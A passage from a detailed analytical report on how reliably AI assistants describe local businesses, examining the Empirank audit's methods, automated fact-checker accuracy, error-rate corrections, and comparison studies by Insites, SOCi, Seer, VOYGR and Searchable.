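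For ChatGPT alone, the overlap in sources within 24 hours was 23 percent. If two answers have the same number of sources, about 62 percent of the second answer's sources are new. That share is close to the weekly turnover SISTRIX found in the UK and not far below the German figure. The comparison is rough because the questions and methods differ, but most of the "drift" may be variation that would also appear in a second run on the same afternoon.

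Pitenin found a similar result for local venues, where answers two weeks apart were about as alike as answers from the same day. *AI Search Citations*, by BrightEdge, another monitoring vendor, describes the core of cited sources as "remarkably stable". The sources in single answers can still change a lot, because BrightEdge measured each website's share of citations across thousands of prompts, and a directory can keep its share while appearing in different answers each week.

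The age of Empirank's data is therefore a smaller concern than its reliance on a single run, at least over a few weeks. OpenAI may change the model or its suppliers of business data over several months, and none of these comparisons covers that.

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt to estimate how often an assistant mentions a brand, and eight for sources. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs nearly always identify the item that most often comes first when it has a clear lead, but only about half the time when two items are close. An accuracy audit might need more runs, because a false claim that appears in one answer out of twenty will usually not appear in any of eight.

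### Other assistants, and the app itself

Asking a different assistant changes the answer more than asking the same one again. On the similarity scale used by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, pairs of answers from the same assistant averaged 0.69, and pairs from different assistants averaged 0.51. For example, when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first in all 200 of their answers, while Perplexity did not list it in any of its 100 answers.

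Assistants also differ widely in which local businesses they recommend. Yext compared answers to 491,972 local questions put to Gemini, Perplexity and models from OpenAI and Anthropic between February and August 2026. All four chose the same top business in 4 percent of cases and four different ones in 48 percent. Some of that disagreement would also appear between two runs of the same assistant, but Yext does not report how much. Directories made up 41 percent of OpenAI's citations and 29 percent of Gemini's, while Gemini cited businesses' own websites more often. An audit of Gemini would therefore cover mostly different businesses and draw on a different mix of pages, and Gemini's error rate could be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

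Answers also differ between OpenAI's app and its programming interface. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT website, and sent each one to the programming interface less than a third of a second after capturing the website's answer. On average, the two shared only 12 percent of the websites they displayed as sources. This partly answers Fishkin's question about whether the programming interface behaves as the app does for real users. Part of the difference is ordinary variation between runs, and part may come from a difference in models, since the website didn't show which model it used for visitors who had not logged in.

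Careful API settings may not remove the difference between the API and the ChatGPT app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour of chatbot apps using the settings available to developers. Those settings do not cover everything that affects an app's answers, such as the rules for when to search and any processing of the finished answer. If Empirank used the API, as the word "configuration" suggests, its 11 percent may not be the rate that ChatGPT's users encounter. Repeating a few dozen of the queries in the app and checking the answers in the same way would give a rough idea of the difference.

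## How reliable an automated fact-check is

The calculations so far assume that Empirank's labels are correct, but AI agents did the quality control. It is unclear from the coverage who assigned the labels, though software probably did that too, given that there were 1,257 claims. If so, the count of 24 comes from an AI checker, a language model that judges whether a claim is true.

The obvious reason to automate a fact-check is cost. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of having three people check a claim from an AI answer at about $7.50. At that rate, checking the claims in Empirank's audit would have cost about $9,400.

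### How an AI checker works

If an assistant describes a Leeds plumber as "a family firm in Headingley that repairs boilers and opens on Saturdays", the checker first splits the sentence into four claims, about ownership, location, boiler repairs and Saturday opening. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, here by adding the plumber's name, and drops anything that is only opinion. Then it writes a search query for each claim and collects pages or extracts from them. Last, it compares each claim with what it found and labels it. Niwa and colleagues use the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", which correspond closely to Empirank's three main labels.

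Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) summarize the method's history in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Two of them work at Factiverse, which sells fact-checking software.) FActScore, from 2023, split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. In 2024, SAFE extended the idea to other subjects and added steps to clarify vague references and discard claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that evidence could verify. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance step discarded too many verifiable claims.

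An automated fact-check can go wrong at every step. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A search can bring up a different plumber with a similar name. It can also miss the one page that confirms a well-documented claim, which is then marked unsupported.

### How OpenAI measures factual errors

OpenAI checks its own models in much the same way and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one test in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the relevant claims in an answer. Other copies of o3 then used the web to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. In another test, an AI grader with web access looked for major and minor errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts.

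Like Empirank, OpenAI reports one rate for claims and another for larger units, in its case whole answers. A chart from the same card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these figures for two of the models:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are surprisingly close. Its answers contained about 7.5 claims each, so if errors were independent, about 29 percent of answers would have at least one error. The answer-level rate is lower than that, probably mainly because it excludes the minor errors that the claim-level rate includes. It is therefore most comparable to the 2.7 percent of businesses with a high-severity error in Empirank's audit, not the 11 percent with any false claim. The comparison is still loose, because OpenAI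 and Empirank may define a serious error differently.

Later cards changed both the prompts and the definitions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still used typical prompts. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1 percent in each of five subject areas, including business and marketing research. *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, the month of the audit. It uses three deliberately hard sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Any error now counts against an answer, not just a major one. The stronger of the two new models cut error rates by about 60 percent on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI warns that the rates themselves do not show how often errors occur in ordinary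 use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports whether an answer to a user-flagged conversation contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. It does not give a rate for individual claims.

The published numbers can also change. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for Astra went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up. That is a lot at rates this low, because the 2.2-point change is larger than Empirank's entire claim-level rate. Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card does not give the number of test items.

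None of these tests reports a separate rate for local recommendations, so they neither confirm nor contradict Empirank's 1.9 percent.

OpenAI compared its GPT-5 grader with people, who agreed with it on 75 percent of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed. This may well be true, but it is OpenAI's interpretation of its own test.

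### Tests against human judges

AI checkers do very well when someone gives them the right answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and an AI grader compared 400 short answers with reference answers. The grader agreed with each person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), was at least 0.93 for every pair. In *CAAFC* (2026), people judged claims from evidence they were given, and kappa between their majority judgment and the AI labels was 0.946. That test used labels on which the AI models were unanimous, so it probably favoured easy cases.

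There is no answer key for claims about a business such as a Leeds plumber. Niwa and colleagues ran a test closer to Empirank's problem, using 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three people labelled the claims using a fixed set of web pages, and six AI models then labelled the 1,738 that could be checked against evidence. Even when given the relevant part of the page that settled the claim, the best four models, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, chose the right label only 74 to 75 percent of the time. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on side details, though the gap was statistically significant for only three.

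The four smaller open models performed worse when they saw the whole answer. One labelled 93 percent of claims as supported, up from 54 percent, although it was instructed to judge only the claim in question. The two commercial models' results changed much less.

In Amatya and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus 84 percent of the time. Where the two agreed, 97 percent of its acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were. VeriScore rejects a claim whenever it finds no support, so a wrong rejection is more like a wrong "unsupported" verdict from Empirank than a wrong "incorrect" one. If 35 percent of Empirank's "unsupported" verdicts were also wrong because its checker missed evidence, about 170 of the 479 claims with that verdict should have been confirmed.

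A large share of unsupported claims does not by itself mean the checking was bad, though. The people who labelled the Japanese claims had about nine candidate pages for each one and still could not settle 32 percent of the claims that could be checked against evidence.

Human judges are an imperfect standard too. The two annotators in the VeriScore test agreed with each other on 78 percent of claims, less often than VeriScore agreed with their consensus. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), VeriScore and people agreed on only 69 percent of scientific claims, with a kappa of 0.27, but the people agreed with one another on only 72 percent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that an AI checker with search tools matched the correct verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did.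 It suggests that people tire and run short of time, and cites evidence that confident wording affects how many errors they notice. AI checkers' results also depend on their instructions. Without the tools, GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts rose from 63 to 78 percent with a more extensive prompt.

Some disagreements between an automated checker and a person are about strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several AI judges and one person labelled the same 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the person accepted. The researchers attribute this to the model's stricter test for overstatement. A checker that strict might label the claim that a plumber "serves all of Leeds" incorrect because the plumber's website leaves out two suburbs.

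High agreement can also mean little when nearly all the labels are the same. Three people reviewed AI verdicts for *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), and two of them endorsed more than 99 percent. The paper treats this as only a limited check because there was almost no variation in the labels. In Empirank's audit, a checker that never labelled a claim incorrect would find no errors, yet it would agree with the published results on whether a claim was incorrect 98 percent of the time.

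### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Sensitivity and specificity describe a checker better than overall agreement does. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the checker labels false, and specificity is the share of all other claims that it does not label false.

Because false claims are rare in this audit, the checker's specificity matters most. Well over 1,200 of the claims were presumably not false. If the checker wrongly flagged 1 percent of those, about 12 of the 24 claims it flagged would be false alarms.

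The observed rate combines the false claims that the checker caught with its false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. To use it properly, a researcher estimates both rates from items that people have labelled. The coverage of Empirank's audit gives neither rate, so the values below are illustrative. The last column uses the same independence formula as before.

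| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected claim-level rate | False claims | Business-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9% | 24 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 1.2% | 14 | 8% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 38 | 19% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 9.1% | 114 | 48% |

With 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, the estimated share of claims that are false is (0.0191 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.2 percent. About 12 of the 24 flags are correct, and the checker has missed about three other false claims. With 60 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity, the estimate is (0.0191 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.999 − 1), or about 3.0 percent. Nearly all the flags are correct, but the checker has missed about 15 false claims.

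The last row has a precedent in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which describes an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the faults in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no faults, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Its task was different from that of Empirank's checker, so the row is a warning about untested checkers, not an estimate of how reliable Empirank's is.

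The formula gives a negative corrected rate if specificity is below about 98.1 percent, because false alarms alone would then outnumber the 24 flags. Specificity can be that low in practice. GPT-5.4 reached 96.8 percent in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where it judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. A checker with the same specificity would raise about 40 false alarms if all 1,257 claims were true. Empirank's checker must have done better on this sample, since it flagged only 24 claims.

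The correction also assumes that the two rates are the same for every kind of claim, but a checker is probably better at checking opening hours than service areas. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak and the denominator is small. It also does not cover the unsupported claims.

PPC Land describes Empirank's quality-control agents as independent. If a second agent had to confirm each flag and made its mistakes independently of the first, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would fall to 0.01 percent, although sensitivity would drop from 80 to 64 percent. But two agents that run on the same model, or read the same search results, will tend to make the same mistakes.

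### When the checker reads the same wrong page

If an assistant takes an old phone number from a directory and the checker finds the same directory, the checker will confirm the number. Empirank's audit is probably exposed to this problem, because 1,064 of its claims came with only third-party sources. In Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by a marketing agency, 59 percent of the sources that AI models cited were third-party sites, where numbers can be out of date. Finding the number in a second directory may not help either, since directories often get their records from the same suppliers. If just 5 percent of Empirank's 749 confirmed claims matched a page that was wrong, that would add 37 false claims, more than the audit found altogether. (The 5 percent is a guess for the sake of the arithmetic.)

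Comparing an automated fact-check with human judges does not reveal the problem if the judges read the same pages as the checker. In the study of scientific claims, the annotators worked mainly from VeriScore's search results, and the paper warns that this may partly explain VeriScore's agreement with them.

One remedy is to restrict what counts as evidence. Niwa and colleagues admitted only pages from 1,397 approved web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. A similar list for plumbers might include trade registers and the firms' own websites but leave out directories. More claims would then be found unsupported. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

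### The unused "outdated" label

Shared sources may also help explain why Empirank labelled nothing outdated: the checker may have confirmed old details from old listings.

Another possibility is that the checker had no date to judge by. Niwa and colleagues attach a reference date to every label, because 46 percent of their questions have answers that can change. Giving the date to the six models they tested significantly changed the scores of three, with at least some forms of evidence. PPC Land does not report whether Empirank's checker had a date. Without one, the checker could also make the opposite mistake. If a plumber changed its hours after Empirank captured the answer but before the check, a claim that was right at the time would look false.

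Empirank could test its checker on claims it knows to be out of date, such as the former addresses of firms that have moved, and count how many the checker labels outdated, incorrect or confirmed. Archived copies of business websites might show whether any of the 24 false claims used to be true.

### What people could add

People would need to recheck only the 24 flagged claims, not all 1,257, to find out how many were false alarms. This would cost about $180 at Niwa and colleagues' price.

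The next step would be to review a random sample of the confirmed claims for false ones that the checker missed. If reviewers checked 200 and found none, the share of false claims among all 749 would probably be below 1.5 percent, or about 11 claims. This review would cost another $1,500. The reviewers should search for evidence themselves, without seeing the checker's label or its sources.

Having more than one reviewer helps with the unsupported claims. Niwa and colleagues let a judgment backed by evidence override "not enough information", so if one person finds the right page and two others find nothing, the first person's judgment stands.

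Calling the businesses would be a more thorough check and would avoid the problem of shared sources. Dialling the number the assistant gave would also test whether it is correct. But an owner may exaggerate the firm's credentials, so a caller should confirm any membership with the body that grants it.

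## Studies that compare AI answers with business listings

Phoning businesses takes time, so several firms instead compare an assistant's answers with a reference listing, a directory record that they treat as correct. They usually use the Google Business Profile, the record behind a business's entry on Google Maps, which the owner can claim and edit. Software can make this comparison thousands of times without anyone having to interpret a sentence. This method produces much higher error rates than Empirank's audit did.

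### Insites and the 10,000 businesses

Insites sells software that marketing agencies use to win local businesses as clients by showing them how they appear in AI answers. It published its study in May 2026, according to its *New Study of 10,000 Local Businesses Reveals What AI Actually Uses* (2026). The company asked ChatGPT and Perplexity directly about each of 10,000 US local businesses from its own platform. Insites' *The AI visibility benchmark* reports that ChatGPT recognized 93.6 percent of them and Perplexity 93.2 percent.

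Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* compares AI assistants' answers with businesses' Google profiles. Its percentages cover only the businesses each assistant found, and one business can appear in several error rows.

| Result | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All details match | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Wrong phone number | 30.1% | 38.8% |
| Wrong website | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Wrong business name | 6.4% | 5.2% |
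| No details match | 1.7% | 1.0% |

With so many businesses, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. What counts as a match is a much bigger question.

Google profiles also contain addresses, opening hours and categories, but the table has no rows for these, and they seem not to have counted toward a full match. If errors in phone number, website and name were independent, all three would be right for 55.2 percent of ChatGPT's results and 48.2 percent of Perplexity's, which is almost exactly the published shares of full matches. Unless errors were heavily concentrated in the same results, few results can have missed a full match only because of a wrong address or wrong hours.

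In Insites' *What AI uses to choose local businesses and what It ignores*, chief executive Andrew Waite attributes the inaccuracies to wrong addresses, opening hours and services, but the published table supports none of these. Insites also claims in its press release that AI is "actively hallucinating information" about every business without accurate details, but the table's only row for likely hallucinations shows 1.7 percent.

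If only the three details in the table counted, the phone number was the only one that differed from the profile in at least half of ChatGPT's failures.

### SOCi and Gemini's perfect score

SOCi, which sells software that manages listings, reviews and search presence for chains, released *The 2026 Local Visibility Index* in January 2026. The report covers about 350,000 US locations of 2,751 brands, most of which have at least 50 branches. It puts the accuracy of business information at 68.3 percent on ChatGPT, 68.0 percent on Perplexity and 100.0 percent on Gemini, Google's assistant.

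SOCi's *The Factors Driving AI Visibility* has a sample of about the same size and describes the questions in more detail. SOCi asked each assistant for a location's name, address, phone number, hours, website, star rating and review count. ChatGPT scored 65.5 percent, Perplexity 69.8 percent and Gemini 99.2 percent.

Neither report defines accuracy, and the definition greatly affects what the scores mean. The index labels its figure "% Profiles Accurate", which suggests that a profile passes only if everything in it is right. If so, seven independent details would each have to be right about 95 percent of the time to give ChatGPT's score of 68 percent. But if 68 percent is the share of individual details that are right, only about 7 percent of profiles would be entirely right. It also matters whether SOCi scored the review counts, because a popular restaurant's count can change overnight.

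ChatGPT's shortfall in accuracy came almost entirely from wrong details, since its business profiles were 99.9 percent complete. Perplexity's profiles were 78.1 percent complete, so missing details may explain some of its shortfall, if SOCi counted them as inaccurate.

Gemini's score of 100 percent is explained by how SOCi checked its answers, which was against the same Google records Gemini took them from. SOCi notes that Gemini draws on Google Maps, "which was our source of truth for profile accuracy". The score shows that Gemini copies accurately and finds the right branch, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the details are true. If 5 percent of Google's records were wrong, Gemini would repeat those errors and still score 100 percent. ChatGPT would be marked wrong each time it gave the correct phone number where Google had an old one. Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is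 up to 30x harder than ranking in Google* repeats the 100 percent figure and mentions that Gemini uses Google Maps, but leaves out that SOCi also used Google Maps to check the answers.

Gemini may still be the most accurate of the three. Google's records are probably right more often than a random directory's, and Gemini can read them directly. To measure any lead, someone would have to grade all three assistants against a standard that does not come from Google, such as phone calls or the businesses' own websites.

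Seer Interactive's study of phone numbers came closest. Among seven AI products, Gemini scored highest, at 89 percent, and ChatGPT scored lowest, at 68 percent. But Seer used three standards of accuracy, and these scores do not fit the overall result for any of them. All seven scores are above two of the overall results (27 and 64 percent) and below the third (93 percent), so it is unclear what Gemini's lead means.

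Insites has announced a quarterly report that will cover seven assistants and search products, three of them Google's. If Insites again uses Google profiles as the reference, those three will have the same advantage that Gemini had in SOCi's study.

SOCi advises brands to correct and complete their listings so that assistants describe them accurately. Its own examples only partly support this advice. Batteries Plus Bulbs, which SOCi presents as a model retailer, has Google profiles that are 99.1 percent complete, yet ChatGPT's accuracy on its branches was 58.1 percent, ten points below the retail average. Liberty Tax also had more complete Google profiles than its competitors but lower accuracy on ChatGPT. The restaurant chain Culver's did slightly better than average. Complete Google profiles may not help much if ChatGPT gets its details elsewhere.

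### Several right phone numbers

A plumber might have a landline, a mobile and a call-tracking number, which forwards calls and lets the plumber count how many came from a particular advert. All three reach the plumber, but a business profile usually shows only one. An assistant that gives either of the others fails a comparison with the profile.

Seer's study shows how large this effect can be. It asked for the phone numbers of well-known companies, such as Chase Bank, in 178 prompts put to seven AI products, and scored the answers in three ways:

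| Standard | Numbers that matched |
|---|---|
| The company's Google Business Profile | 27% |
| The company's customer service pages | 64% |
| The page the AI product cited | 93% |

The error rate is 73, 36 or 7 percent, depending on the standard. Seer suggests that Google profiles did badly because they tend to show corporate numbers, while people asking an assistant usually want customer service. For IHG, the hotel group, Seer found one number in Google's AI summary, another on a complaints site, and a list by country on IHG's website. Seer thinks all of these numbers may reach IHG.

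Each of the three standards has a flaw. The first counts valid numbers as errors. The second may do the same if a company has more numbers than its customer service pages list. The third accepts any number the assistant copied accurately, including a scammer's number from a forum.

Insites acknowledges that call-tracking numbers probably explain some of its mismatches and says the real error rate "may be a little lower than it looks". It could be much lower, because Insites sampled businesses from a marketing platform, and businesses that use marketing agencies are especially likely to have call-tracking numbers. Seer's 37-point gap between Google profiles and customer service pages doesn't apply directly to Insites's results, because a big company has more phone numbers than a plumber does.

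Websites and names can also differ harmlessly. An assistant might give a chain's home page where the profile links to the branch's page, or write "Smith Plumbing" for "Smith Plumbing & Heating Ltd". Insites considers website and name errors "harder to explain away", but does not explain in its articles how its software decides that two names or web addresses match.

### How often assistants mix businesses up

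Two of the studies measured how often the assistant described a different business altogether. This is a worse error than a wrong phone number, which may not belong to anyone.

In Insites' study, ChatGPT got every detail wrong for 1.7 percent of the businesses it claimed to know. Insites believes ChatGPT was describing rivals or unrelated companies in these cases. The figure would not include partial mix-ups. If ChatGPT gave the right name with another firm's phone number, Insites would count only a wrong phone number.

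LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026), a press release from August, gives a higher figure, 5 percent. It describes a test of 250 companies in 20 industries on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Five percent is only 12 or 13 of those companies, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 to 8 percent.

The two results may be closer than they look. LLM Listed used four assistants, and a company probably counted as confused if any of them got it wrong. If no two assistants confused the same company, the average rate per assistant would be about 1.25 percent, slightly below Insites' figure for ChatGPT. The press release is also inconsistent about what the 5 percent measures. Its headline and opening describe it as a share of companies, but the release repeats the figure in a list made up mostly of shares of responses.

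LLM Listed reports that assistants identified a company's core purpose in 92 percent of responses, its headquarters in 85 percent and its founders in 70 percent. It also reports that they "materially" misunderstood local businesses four times as often as national brands. That fits the idea that assistants know less about obscure firms, but the release does not define "materially" or name the records LLM Listed checked against. The release also announces a paid service to find and address such errors.

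A much smaller study suggests that the main difficulty is identifying the right business. WebMax Canada (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about 16 Canadian businesses and found them generally very accurate once they had identified the right one. Results varied more when the public information was old or conflicting. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate.

### Asking as a customer would

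Birdeye's *AI vs. traditional search* (2025) starts with a need, as customers usually do, while the accuracy tests by Insites and SOCi start with a named business. Birdeye, which sells listing and review software, ran more than 2,400 local searches on Google, Bing, Yelp, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Grok, and published the results in August 2025. The March 2026 update has "2026" in its title but describes the same searches, so the results concern models that are now well over a year old.

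Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers* compared search engines, Yelp and AI assistants on searches for dentists, healthcare, restaurants and self-storage, all in Illinois. Google and Bing ranked highest, roughly tied. Yelp and ChatGPT followed, close together, and then Gemini and the other assistants, with DeepSeek last. ChatGPT returned 40 percent fewer listings than Google and Bing. Unlike the search engines, the assistants invented businesses, recommended closed or distant ones, and put others in the wrong category, such as general dentists presented as orthodontists.

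ChatGPT ranked above Gemini in Birdeye's study, the reverse of SOCi's result. Birdeye also scored distance and relevance, so an assistant could get every address right and still score badly. Birdeye found more severe errors in suburban and rural areas than in cities, but its article reports severity on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives no error rate to compare with Empirank's.

VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* is more recent and does give rates. In February and March 2026, VOYGR gave models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity 345 prompts about places in more than 50 cities. Some prompts asked for recommendations and others for opening hours, routes or help with a booking. VOYGR discloses that it sells a service that checks whether businesses exist and are open.

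It reports that even the best system, GPT-5.2 with search, recommends a place that is invented, closed or in the wrong area 8 percent of the time. That is probably too high. The model's accuracy score was 92 percent, but VOYGR's scoring counts each such place twice in the denominator. If the 8 percent is simply what remains of the score, the share of bad recommendations was about 4 percent or less. (Eight percent is also the share of GPT-5.2's answers that scored below 70 out of 100 overall, which may be what VOYGR had in mind.)

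Gemini had the lowest rate of these serious errors, at 1.6 percent. But VOYGR used Gemini as the judge, with Google Search and Google Maps as evidence, so this result has the same weakness as SOCi's.

VOYGR's test can detect errors that a study of known businesses will miss. Without search, Claude listed five yoga studios in a Portland neighbourhood, with prices, but four of them did not exist. When VOYGR asked for help booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had closed for good, all seven configurations it tested gave booking advice. An assistant could give Proper's name, address and phone number correctly and still make this error.

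### Why the rates are so much higher than Empirank's

Empirank found at least one false claim about 11 percent of businesses. Insites found at least one mismatch for 44 percent of the businesses ChatGPT had information about. Both figures count businesses, so the 44 percent is more comparable to Empirank's 11 percent than to its 1.9 percent, which is the share of claims that were false.

Insites counts a business as correct only if all three details match, so its figure is much higher than its error rate for any single detail. That rule does not explain the gap with Empirank, whose business-level rate works the same way with about seven claims per business. The gap is wider for single details. Insites' three error rates average 17 percent, while 3.1 percent of the claims Empirank could settle were false.

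Phone numbers explain much more of the gap between the two studies. Without them, between 16 and 22 percent of businesses in Insites' study would have a mismatch on ChatGPT, again assuming that only three details counted. This is much closer to Empirank's 11 percent. The published data don't show which of the mismatched phone numbers were wrong, but Insites could check by calling a few hundred of them.

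The difference in the results for names may come mostly from how Empirank built its sample. If Empirank had kept the nine recommendations it dropped for unclear identity, up to about 5 percent of its identity claims would have failed, compared with 6.4 percent in Insites' study.

Insites also asked about every business, while Empirank checked only recommended ones, which are probably better documented. Insites could use its existing data to test how much this matters, because it also asked both assistants for recommendations. ChatGPT never recommended 40.9 percent of the businesses. Insites' articles do not give a separate mismatch rate for recommended businesses, but the published totals allow rough estimates. If ChatGPT recommended none of the businesses it did not know, and mismatches were twice as common among the other businesses it never recommended as among those it did, the mismatch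 rate for recommended businesses would still be about 32 percent. It would fall to 12 percent only if every business that ChatGPT knew but never recommended had a mismatch. Selection probably explains part of the gap but not most of it.

Insites also had no equivalent of Empirank's "unsupported" label, and counted any detail that didn't match the Google profile as wrong. If an assistant gives the mobile number on a plumber's website but the plumber's Google profile shows a landline, Empirank would presumably confirm the number, but Insites would count it as an error. Rechecking Empirank's 182 businesses against their Google profiles would show how much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from the difference in standards alone.

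In a London study, the share of businesses described inaccurately depended heavily on what counted as inaccurate. Lagonsin (2026), in *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests*, reports that the monitoring firm Searchable questioned three assistants more than 13,000 times about 165 businesses and checked the answers against LinkedIn profiles and Companies House, the UK's official company register. Searchable announced that the assistants had described 93 percent of the businesses inaccurately. But they stated at least one false fact about only half of the small and medium-sized firms and 32 percent of the large ones. The rest of the 93 percent must come from incomplete or missing answers.

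The finding that half the businesses were affected is less alarming than it sounds, because each business was the subject of about 79 answers. If errors were independent, a false fact in fewer than one answer in 100 would be enough for half the businesses to have at least one false claim made about them.

The published data are not enough to check for other differences between the studies. Insites and Empirank may have tested different OpenAI models. The two samples may also contain different trades, and businesses on a marketing platform may have unusually untidy records.

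### What a listing cannot check

Listings can be wrong, and Insites, which chose the Google Business Profile as the nearest thing to an owner-verified record, concedes that many small businesses let theirs go out of date. Some owners have never claimed theirs. In SOCi's index, even large financial services brands had claimed only 88.7 percent of their Google profiles, and the insurer Transamerica only 66.2 percent. Small independent firms may well do worse. An official register is not necessarily better for this purpose, because a UK company's registered address may be its accountant's office.

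A listing also includes little about what a plumber does or is qualified to do. It gives a broad category such as "plumber", but may not show whether the firm repairs gas boilers, is licensed to do so or guarantees its work. A comparison with Google profiles would probably not have tested any of the accreditation claims in Empirank's audit. LLM Listed examined services and found that 28 percent of responses omitted important products, services or specialisms. Such omissions are different from false claims, since an incomplete answer can be entirely true.

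Reputation is even harder to check. Insites asked both assistants whether each business was good value, fast and competent, and had them rate their own answers from very negative to very positive. ChatGPT rated its answers positive or very positive about 79.8 percent of the time and very negative 0.5 percent of the time. These ratings measure the tone of the answers, not whether the plumbers were any good.

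## Studies in which businesses grade the facts themselves

A plumber knows without looking it up whether the firm repairs gas boilers, belongs to a trade association and still charges £80 for a call-out. Staff can therefore settle many claims that Empirank had to leave unsupported and that no Google profile covers. But they have an interest in how their business is described, and usually nobody checks their grading.

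### Searchable's 32,556 facts

The largest study of this kind is Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report*. By 29 July 2026, staff at 1,704 brands had used Searchable's monitoring tool to grade 32,556 facts that AI assistants stated about their brands. They had marked 3,005 of these facts (9.2 percent) as false.

ChatGPT supplied 20,359 of the graded facts, and staff marked 8.1 percent of those false. The rate was 11.5 percent for Perplexity (6,676 facts) and 11.4 percent for AI Overviews (4,881 facts), the summaries Google shows with its search results. Different brands may have graded different assistants, so this was not a controlled comparison. But Perplexity also did worse than ChatGPT in Searchable's separate study of British high-street retailers, reported by Retail Focus, giving inaccurate answers in 10 percent of cases against ChatGPT's 4 percent. Insites found the same order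 when it compared answers with Google profiles.

The rate varied more by type of fact than by assistant:

| Type of fact | Marked false |
|---|---|
| Pricing | 13.5% |
| Funding and financials | 10.9% |
| Integrations and technology | 10.6% |
| Partnerships and clients | 9.9% |
| Reviews and ratings | 8.8% |
| Products and services | 8.6% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 7.2% |
| History and founding | 6.9% |
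| Location and coverage | 4.8% |
| Awards and certifications | 3.4% |

Searchable's explanation is that facts that change often are more likely to be out of date. That fits the top of the table, but "false" here covers details that are outdated, belong to another brand, or are fabricated. Searchable does not publish the share of each, which would show whether old prices are the main problem.

Empirank labelled nothing outdated, but an employee who raised the call-out fee last month will spot the old one at once.

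Staff of businesses with up to 50 employees marked 9.4 percent of facts false, compared with 7.4 percent at businesses with 51 to 250 employees and 6.3 percent at larger ones. Searchable suggests that assistants have less to read about small firms and fill the gaps with guesses. Some of the difference could also come from how much the graders know, since the owner of a six-person firm knows nearly everything about it, while a marketing assistant at a large company may not know that a partnership ended in March.

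Searchable's London study, which used public records instead of staff, also found more errors about smaller firms. According to Lagonsin, the assistants fabricated information in 5 percent of cases for small and medium-sized firms and 2 percent for large ones. They confused the smaller firms with other businesses in 4 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for large firms. The size gap is therefore probably real, even if grading by staff adds to it.

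The breakdowns by sector and country are harder to use. AI companies had the highest rate of any sector (18.5 percent) and New Zealand had the highest of any country (15.7 percent), but Searchable does not give the number of brands behind either figure. A few badly described companies could put a small country at the top.

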